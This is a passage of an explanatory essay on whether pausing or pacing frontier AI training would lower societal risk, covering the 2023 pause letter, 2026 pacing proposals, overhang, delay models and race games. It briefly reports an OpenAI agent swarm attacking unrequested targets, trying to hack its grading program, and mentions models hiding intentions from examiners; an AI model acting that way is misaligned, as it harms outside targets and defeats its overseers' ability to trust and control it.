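# Would a temporary pause on large AI training runs reduce risk to society, and can AI's consequences be studied at small scale?

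## The proposal to pause large training runs and the idea of studying AI at small scale

Companies train AI systems such as ChatGPT by running a program over enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting it until it does well at tasks people care about. A frontier training run produces a model meant to be more capable than any that exists, and only a few companies can afford one. Since 2023 researchers, politicians and, more recently, the heads of those companies have argued over whether to pause such runs so that safety research and law can catch up. Nobody has seen what a much more capable AI does to a society, and it is unclear, and also disputed, how much researchers can learn in advance from trials with volunteers, simulations or pilots in a single town.

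### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, brought the idea of a pause to public attention with its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week earlier. According to the letter, the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key developers, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly.

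The Future of Life Institute called for a fairly narrow pause, covering only the training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or withdraw any system already on the market. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" had no exact meaning, it suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. It cited the halt in recombinant DNA research around the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent.

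During the six months, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts were to audit the protocols. Developers would also work on making existing models more accurate and easier to understand. They would help governments set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing power, settle who pays when AI causes harm, and prepare for economic and political disruption. The institute conceded that this work would take longer than six months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models and the letter's first signatory, told a press conference that six months was "not going to be enough", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He still supported the pause, arguing that society had to start somewhere.

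Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter became news, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total reached 27,565 by 5 May and later passed 30,000. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, also signed. The count is weak evidence of what experts thought of a six-month halt, because pranksters added false names in the first days and some genuine signatories hedged their support.

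No laboratory complied. When the six months ran out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws. Six months later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and had if anything sped up. By then he could list some government action: a US executive order on safety testing, a declaration that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter brought about. Because training never stopped, the episode provides no direct evidence about how a pause affects risk.

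People inside the AI industry revived the idea in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower growth in capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the general idea within nine hours. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted or delayed some of their training that year.

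### Where a halt can fall

The effect of a pause depends on which stage of development it stops. A frontier model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes this stage as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task. Developers then refine it using several methods, including reinforcement learning (RL), in which they set the model tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, and reward successful attempts. The company's staff then start using the model for work that includes writing code and running experiments for its successor. Finally, the company releases the model by giving customers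 access, for example through a website, or by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. These stages overlap, and companies keep updating models after release.

A halt can fall at any of these points. Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit at the same stage, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but ranks it below other proposals. Pachocki concedes that the limit misses progress outside pretraining.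 This is a serious weakness because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, recent gains had come increasingly from later training and from letting models compute for longer when in use. A company that stopped only its pretraining could keep improving its existing base models.

Amodei favours a later pause, between a model's training and its internal use. A company would wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model before using it for AI research, as described in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build better AI models, which then do the same. Companies may continue training during the wait, with help from older models.

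A pause could also apply only to releases. Companies would withhold new models from the public for a time but continue using them internally. This would prevent some misuse, but it would also make it harder for society to know what systems the companies had, because outsiders know very little about models that are only used internally.

### Pause, pacing and ban

A pause is a temporary halt to some or all frontier training. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Not everyone separates the two terms this way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as controlling when models above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction, and a temporary halt would be one way to do that. However, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training".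 Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it.

One concrete version of the proposal is a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that may go to making models more capable. Training continues under the cap, but with less computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a scheme in which companies disclose how they use their chips and an independent auditor checks the figures. In its illustration, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, and the freed chips go to serving customers, safeguards and other research.

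The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The proposal is sometimes taken for a permanent ban, but those conditions might be met in a few years. They might also never be met, so it is not a timed pause either.

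The amount of time each side thinks safety work needs matters more than these labels. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants companies to slow down but calls pausing "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would let development resume as slowly as competition with China allowed.

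### What a halt to training could touch

Societal risk is the chance of harm to many people or to shared institutions. Sorting it into four kinds is useful because pausing training would affect some much more than others.

Misuse is deliberate harm done with AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks or making weapons. Much of it needs no new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it. A pause in training would not stop this misuse. It could only delay the additional help that new models would give, though that help may be important. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

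Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This risk depends most on models that do not exist yet. The same report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. By September 2026 Amodei was much more worried, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. A halt could reduce this risk directly, but only if it covered companies' internal use of models, since a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it.

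Economic disruption covers lost jobs, falling wages and failing businesses. The report found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Employers are still working out how to use existing models, so some of this disruption would probably continue during a six-month pause. A longer pause might limit how many kinds of work AI could eventually take over.

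The last kind is damage to knowledge and institutions: propaganda, declining skill at judging what is true, and strain on schools, courts and elections. A halt to training would probably help least here, because existing models already write fluent falsehoods. The report cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and make people trust automated output too readily. Both effects come from using the tools, so reducing them would require changes to products already on sale. The 2023 letter did ask developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate, but a halt to training would not achieve that by itself.

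Here, a pause reduces risk if total risk, both during the pause and in the years after it, ends up lower than it would have been had training continued. To use invented numbers, if the next generation of models has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whenever somebody builds it, a six-month pause makes those six months safer but doesn't by itself change the 10%. If developers use the time to find better safeguards, the risk might fall to 8%, and the pause would have worked. But chips, data and ideas may also accumulate during the pause and allow a sudden jump afterwards, an effect known as overhang, or a less careful company may take the lead. The risk might then rise to 12%, and the pause would have made matters worse. Six months without a catastrophe therefore wouldn't show whether the pause had worked, since all three outcomes are consistent with it.

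The sum also has to include all four kinds of risk, which may not rise and fall together. A pause could reduce risk and still not be worthwhile if it delayed medicines that would have saved many lives. Whether a pause is worthwhile is a separate question from whether it makes society safer.

### Learning from small studies

Amodei complained that nobody could say "what would you do with the extra time" that the 2023 pause proposal would provide. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei wrote that studying them to learn about the dangers of later models felt like running experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology, but considers today's models capable enough to be worth studying. Whether or not this was fair to the 2023 models, the argument concerns how much researchers can learn about a system they fear from a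 smaller version of it.

A scaled-down study is research on AI's effects that uses fewer people, a smaller place, a shorter time or a weaker model than the case of interest. In an imaginary town, 1,000 job seekers compete for 100 vacancies, so without AI each person has a 10% chance of a job. A researcher picks 100 of them by lottery and gives them an AI tool that writes excellent application letters. Twenty of them (20%) find work, and the other 900 people fill the remaining 80 vacancies (about 9%). The tool seems to have more than doubled people's chances. But if everyone had it, there would still be 100 vacancies for 1,000 people, and each person's chance would be 10% again.

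The trial went wrong because of interference, the effect of one person's use of AI on people who do not use it. The winners of the lottery took jobs from the losers, so the losers no longer showed what life without the tool would have been like. Wider adoption can also cause an equilibrium effect, a change in prices, wages, norms or competition that appears only when many people adopt something. Once every letter is excellent, employers learn nothing from letters, and they may start hiring through personal contacts or paying less to applicants they cannot tell apart. Even a carefully run trial with 100 users would not show this effect.

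External validity is how far a study's result holds for other people, places, times and scales. It can fail because of interference or equilibrium effects, or simply because the place or the technology is different. The next town may have more vacancies than applicants, or next year's tool may do the whole job search by itself. Similarly, tests of the models themselves before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

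A pause helps more if people can learn something while the largest runs are stopped. Edward Hughes, a researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, argued in a comment on the statement that good outcomes depend on understanding how large numbers of people use AI together, and that this understanding takes time. A halt like the one proposed in 2023 would help such research in one way. Existing models would stay in use while training of stronger ones stopped, so a study lasting several months could finish before a new model made its results out of date.

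The halt could not show researchers what the next model will do. Aguirre defends calling large training runs "experiments", arguing that their builders do not know what capabilities or risks will result. If the worst dangers appear only in more capable models, or only after a whole economy has adopted them, small studies may miss them however long the pause lasts, and the pause would have to be justified by other benefits, such as better security, new laws or a treaty. If small studies do predict large-scale effects, researchers can run many of them without a pause. The argument for a pause would then depend on whether the answers arrive before the next model does.

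## Theoretical models of when delay lowers risk

### The basic argument

Making AI safe takes time. If developers reach a dangerous level of capability before anyone knows how to control models at that level, the result could be a catastrophe, so holding developers back until safety research catches up should lower the risk. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes the point more harshly. Suppose that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if it slows AI development a great deal. Anyone who accepts this and still opposes slowing down has a position for those scenarios that amounts to "our plan is to die". (Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, but the essay gives his own views.)

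This is a strong argument for having brakes, but whether using them for six months in a particular year would lower risk depends on several further assumptions. Safety researchers must be able to do useful work during the pause with the models they already have. The pause must also delay the arrival of dangerous models. If developers fully catch up in the month after it ends, the researchers have gained little. Whoever builds the dangerous models after the pause must be at least as careful as whoever would have built them without it. And no other disaster must happen during the delay.

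Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They disagreed about what a pause was, whether one was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse.

### Whether researchers could use the time

A pause on frontier training stops the supply of new models to study, which may hurt safety research more than the extra time helps it. Engineers rarely get a complicated system right the first time, so they test it, fix what fails and try again. A pause interrupts this process because researchers have only older models, which may not have the faults that matter. Critics of a pause point to the years before 2020, when people who worried about advanced AI had nothing like it to experiment on and wrote theory instead. The critics say much of that theory had little bearing on the language models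 companies later built.

Amodei's question about the 2023 proposal, "what would you do with the extra time", is a fair test for any pause. He thought it had no good answer then because the models were too weak to be worth studying. That is close to the critics' premise, but in 2026 he reaches the opposite conclusion from it, because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets also tried to hack the program that graded its work, and agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, behavior nobody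 could have studied in a model from 2023.

The objection is therefore weaker than it was, but it still applies. Researchers will eventually learn all they can from a fixed set of models, and they would always learn something more from the next one.

The same question affects how long a pause should last. Carlsmith wants most of the time spent on automated alignment research, in which AI models do the work, because human researchers are scarce and slow. A pause of a few years might then achieve a lot, provided its rules leave enough computing power for this research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, think that people at today's level of intelligence cannot solve alignment. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological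 brains. On their view, a six-month pause makes sense only as the start of a longer one.

### Overhang

Two trends give a rough sense of the size of the overhang, the stock of chips and ideas that builds up during a pause. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If both trends continued through a six-month pause, cheaper chips and better algorithms would together let the same budget buy nearly twice as much training afterwards.

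However, developers would have made those gains gradually without the pause. On this simple account, overhang can at worst cancel the delay, and the harm comes from the sudden jump in capability. With steady progress, people can find the flaws in each generation of models before a stronger one arrives, and use models they have already tested to help check the next. After a jump, they have missed a generation they could have studied and used in this way. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, includes this risk in a long list of ways a pause could backfire, along with an extreme case in which the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them any more.

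The effect of a pause depends partly on what it covers. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause reduces both capabilities research and the computing power for experiments. Halting only the largest runs would do little to reduce either. Developers could also restart in steps, raising the permitted size of a training run every few months, so that the increase was gradual rather than sudden. That would lengthen the delay and require companies or governments to keep to a schedule when the incentive to abandon it was greatest.

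Some opponents of a pause fear the opposite of overhang. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a self-reinforcing cycle of investment, and that a pause would scare investors away, leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. Overhang and lost investment could both occur to some degree, but a pause that drives investors away is unlikely to leave the industry with a huge stock of unused chips.

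### Pausing early or late

Bostrom also worries that if a pause comes too early, people will conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause later, when it would be useful. One answer is a conditional pause. Developers or regulators agree in advance on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without help. If a model does too well on the tests, its developer must stop making more capable ones until it shows that its safeguards are good enough. Compared with an immediate halt, this lets safety researchers study more capable models, and it does not ask anyone to give up something they are already doing. Most people can also accept the principle that a model should not be built if it would be very dangerous. But a conditional pause is harder to explain and easier to game, and it fails if the tests miss the danger.

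Bostrom's own models also favour a late pause. They concern the launch of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can, and of superintelligence, which would far outperform them. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can study only its precursors. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, researchers can study it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls very fast for some weeks or months, a little more slowly for about another year, and then for several years at roughly the same rate as before the system existed, until progress almost stops. A month of waiting therefore lowers risk the most just after the system exists and before its general release. Bostrom's slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, he finds it best to speed up early development to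 reach the productive months sooner.

The shape of that curve is a reasonable assumption, but nobody has observed the risk from an AGI fall over time. The case for hurrying through the first stage depends heavily on how steeply that risk falls.

In a further version of the model, Bostrom adds safety tests. Instead of picking a launch date, the developer follows a rule of launching early if the tests go well and continuing to work if they do not. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a given test 20% of the time. If it did not improve between tests, it would pass three in a row about half the time, while a system with a 10% chance would do so 73% of the time. Three passes would therefore be very weak evidence of which system the developer had. Tests like these can identify a terrible system, but they would be a poor guide to when a conditional pause should end.

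In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) thinks that an immediate pause would be hard to achieve but a later one would be harder still. This seems plausible because more money will be at stake, and if AI does much of the research by then, the dangerous period may last only weeks. Amodei already believes that AI's growing ability to build the next generation has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

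The 2023 campaign partly tested the fear that a call for a pause could waste the public's willingness to accept one. The campaign failed and no catastrophe followed, yet three years later employees and heads of the same companies took up a milder version of the idea. So a failed call for a pause did not discredit all later ones, though it is still unknown whether an actual pause that seemed pointless would. The risk of wasting public willingness is also smaller if restraint is not a single event. Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer can realistically meet before moving on.

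### Pauses that do not end

In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would end up with an indefinite pause. He defined this as legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. Governments might pass such a law openly, or tighten safety rules until nobody could comply. They might also extend a pause meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which later became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants.

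Barnett thinks AI could easily go the same way. If developers must prove that a new model is safe before the pause ends, they may never manage it, because a model might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Overhang makes this worse, since the longer the pause lasts, the bigger the jump people must accept when they lift it. People with other reasons to want a ban, such as fear for their jobs, could also take over the cause.

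A very long pause would need very strong enforcement. Barnett calculates that if an international ban on chip technology raised hardware prices by 1,000%, ordinary progress might cancel the increase in about a decade. Algorithms are harder to control than hardware because researchers can improve them in small experiments and share them as text. Barnett concludes that a global police state may be the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, also finds the surveillance needed to stop algorithmic research much scarier than monitoring chips. He thinks controlling computing power alone could work for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research anyway.

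In a short post, *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) considers the fear of an endless pause close to absurd. Grace compares it to a person on fire who does not want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that if AI is as beneficial as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and that there is no reason to trust the present generation's judgement over that of its successors. Grace adds that the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too late.

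Barnett and Grace are partly talking about different lengths of delay. Even if restrictions lasted fifteen years, as Barnett fears, Grace could still be right that humanity would not wait for centuries. Her claim about the relative harms matters more, and it is hard to assess without deciding how much a decade of delay would harm the people who would die during it.

Bostrom recognises a trade-off between making a pause hard to evade and keeping it from becoming permanent. A strict global agreement might become a permanent ban because AI work could not continue anywhere, whereas under a loose one it would continue in the least cooperative states. The risk of permanence is smallest for pauses that companies can arrange themselves. Bostrom is fairly relaxed about a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A legal moratorium would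 be less likely to become permanent if it expired unless legislators renewed it, although Germany's moratorium also started with a time limit.

### Other dangers and postponed benefits

A pause prolongs any dangers we face without more advanced AI and postpones its benefits. Bostrom's paper examines these drawbacks most carefully. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and he deliberately counts only the interests of people now alive.

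The simplest version of his model ignores timing. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching it has a probability x of immediately killing everyone. Average life expectancy still rises as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

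With timing, the question becomes how long to wait for a safer launch. Let p be the risk if the launch happened today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. While people wait, the launch gets safer and some of them die. The gain and the loss balance when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), and the best delay is the time it takes to get there:

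t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not pay at all.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk starts at 20% and halves every three years. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, from the 40 years that people have left. The launch should then come when the risk has fallen to 9.5%, after 3.2 years. Carlsmith thinks that 2.5% is importantly too high and uses 0.75%, the share of the world's population that dies each year. He also applies the same logic to civilisation as a whole, with a guess of 0.1% a year for the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The results differ a great deal:

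| Who is at risk while waiting | Background risk per year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 3.2 years |
| People now alive, Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 8.4 years |
| Civilisation, Carlsmith's guess | 0.1% | 16.6 years |

The last row assumes safe superintelligence would remove the background risk entirely. All three rows assume safety work keeps halving the risk at the same pace, which is optimistic over 16 years. Still, the choice of background risk makes a fivefold difference to the answer, and part of that choice is ethical. Carlsmith calls it a "morally glaring omission" to leave out future generations when the whole future of humanity is at stake. Bostrom leaves them for later work and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

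The formula gives the longest delays when safety work reduces risk at a moderate pace. If the risk halved only every 30 years, the formula would give no delay at Bostrom's death rate, because people would die faster than the launch got safer. If it halved every three months, the best delay would be about 14 months, because most of the risk would be gone by then. So, at least on Bostrom's terms, someone very pessimistic about safety research should not necessarily want a longer pause, unless the initial risk is so high that launching would never be worthwhile.

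Conditions may also change during the wait. Bostrom thinks AI just short of AGI is more likely to raise death rates than lower them, through new biological weapons, swarms of drones or a major war, which would favour a shorter delay. An effective treatment for ageing would favour a longer one. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst-off would favour a shorter delay.

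Leopold Aschenbrenner gave another, economic reason for hurrying in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), a paper he later revised with Philip Trammell. He argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it already knows how to build doomsday technologies but is still too poor to spend much on protection. In Bostrom's summary, faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival even if it raised the risk in the near term. The argument works for dangers that accumulate each year, such as nuclear war. It is less persuasive for a danger that comes from taking a particular step before anyone knows how to take it safely, because growth brings that step closer too. Supporters of a pause mainly fear this second kind of danger from AI.

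This is a weak objection to a six-month pause if the risk is around 20% and safety work can halve it in three years. It becomes a serious objection when the risk is already low, when safety work barely reduces it, or when the pause lasts for decades.

### Rivals

The models so far have had one decision-maker, but a developer or country that pauses has rivals who may not. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. Carlsmith thinks this description may be too gloomy and gives a simple example. If your country builds superintelligence and its rival does not, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and the rival leads whatever world survives.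 If neither rushes, the chance of extinction is eventually only 10%, and the world order is something in between.

When the rival is rushing, your country should probably rush too, because coming first means both a lower risk and a better outcome. But when the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and a better place in the surviving world may not be worth that. To see how this works, give some invented values to the outcomes: 0 for extinction, 100 for a world that your country leads, 50 for one that the rival leads and 75 for a shared one. If both rush, assume that each is equally likely to come first. Your country's expected results are then:

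| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country waits | 67.5 | 20 |
| Your country rushes | 50 | 35 |

Each side does best to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. An agreement to hunt the stag needs no enforcement, but each hunter needs good reason to expect the other to turn up.

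With these risks, the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma only if your country values the shared world at less than about 56. If the shared world is worth the average of a world your country leads and one the rival leads, your country would have to value the rival's world at less than about 11, almost as little as extinction. Some people in both Washington and Beijing may feel that way. A more likely problem is that a government does not believe in the risk. A government that puts the chance of extinction from rushing at 5% will rush, because it expects a value of 95 from rushing against a rival that waits. Carlsmith accepts that the game is no longer a stag hunt with such a player, who would not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

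The 10% figure also needs justification. Holding back lowers the risk only if somebody uses the time to make the eventual system safer, so the game depends on the basic argument. If both sides wait six months, learn nothing and then rush, the risk is again 50% or 60%.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, without the option of waiting together. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger. The danger also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is in a close race has a reason to take less care.

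In Carlsmith's game, each side benefits if it can see that the other has stopped. In the race model by Armstrong and his colleagues, teams cannot stop, and a team can be careful without losing the race only if it is well ahead. If the leader alone paused, the gap would close and every team could be less careful afterwards. Which model fits better depends largely on whether the main rivals can stop at the same time and see that the others have stopped.

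A company might try to move the industry from one situation to the other by pausing first. Critics of this idea usually assume the company would stop for good. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which means campaigning mainly for companies to stop alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited version, in which a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, moves the staff to safety research and products, and starts again if the others do not follow. In the stag hunt, this is like setting out for the forest and turning back if nobody comes. The company loses some of its lead, but it may give rivals a reason to expect cooperation.

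Irving doubts that a promise to pause if others do would be easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors' behaviour and intentions, which companies tend not to do.

### A worked example

The following example combines several of these effects, using invented numbers. Suppose that the first company to build a very powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that this chance halves with every three years of usable safety work. If researchers can use all of a six-month pause, the risk falls to 20% × 2^(−0.5/3), or 17.8%. If they can use only 30% of it, because they lack suitable models, staff or computing power, the risk falls only to 19.3%.

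Suppose the pause lets a less careful developer, whose risk is 25%, take the lead with probability q. The total risk is then (1 − q) × 17.8% + q × 25%, which exceeds the original 20% when q is above about 30%. If only 30% of the time is usable, the pause increases risk when q is above about 12%. The table also includes a much more careless rival and a late pause of the kind Bostrom favours, in which work on the finished system halves the risk in a single year.

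| Use of the six months | Risk if the lead holds | Break-even q, rival's risk 25% | Break-even q, rival's risk 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the time | 17.8% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% of the time | 19.3% | 12% | 3% |
| All of the time, on a finished system | 14.1% | 54% | 23% |

Overhang would narrow these margins. If the lead holds, a jump in capabilities at the end of the pause would cancel the benefit if it multiplied the remaining risk by 1.12 in the first row or 1.035 in the second. These thresholds are low because a short pause reduces risk by at most 2.2 percentage points in those rows. If the catastrophe is human extinction, a 2.2-point reduction is still an enormous gain.

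For people now alive, whether waiting makes sense can depend on the share of time that is usable. If 30% is usable, Bostrom's formula gives no delay at the 2.5% annual death rate he uses, but a delay of nearly 12 years at Carlsmith's 0.75%.

Nobody has measured most of these inputs. The 20% is an opinion, and Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability because it depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models. The difference in risk between developers is also a guess, as is the chance that a pause would change who leads, which would depend on how long the pause lasted and who took part. Researchers have estimated the trends behind overhang, but not the extra danger from a sudden jump. Death rates are well known, unlike the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes.

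The most important unknown is probably how fast safety work lowers the risk. Amodei expects a year or two to make a great difference. Lifland does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. If the risk halved every three years, two extra years would lower it from 20% to 12.6%, and reaching 1% would take 13 years. If it halved every six months, two years would be almost enough to reach 1%. Safety researchers can count the failures they have fixed in existing models, but they have no accepted way to estimate from that count how much they have reduced the chance of catastrophe from the next model.

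## Forecasting models of how much time a pause would buy

Halting one part of AI development for six weeks delays powerful AI by less than six weeks, because the rest of the work continues. Estimating the delay requires a model of where AI progress comes from, and most published estimates come from one model, built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. These estimates range from two or three days for a six-week halt to pretraining to about a year for a tight compute cap.

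### From a rule to a delay

In the forecasting model, an AI system's capabilities depend on its effective compute, which is the computing power used to train it multiplied by how efficiently the software uses that power. If researchers discover how to train an equally good system with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Finding such improvements takes labour, which comes from people and increasingly from AI, and computing power to run experiments. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, but better AI speeds up the search.

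The forecasters then ask when AI will pass several milestones. The first is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is full automation of AI research, when a company would rather have AIs alone do its research than the best human team working without AI. After that, AI outperforms top experts at almost everything and can do nearly all white-collar work.

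*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the date of the first milestone from the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple calculation shows how the third measure gives a date. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

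The starting figure is very uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. In a survey, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts from 4. The full forecasts are wider still. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's runs from June 2027 to October 2070.

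The forecasters estimate how much a rule would delay a milestone by comparing the milestone's date with and without the rule. They do this under many combinations of assumptions and report the median difference. An error that shifts both dates equally doesn't change the difference, so the delay should be less uncertain than the dates, though Lifland still describes the uncertainty as high.

### What each rule would buy

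| Rule | Estimate by | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
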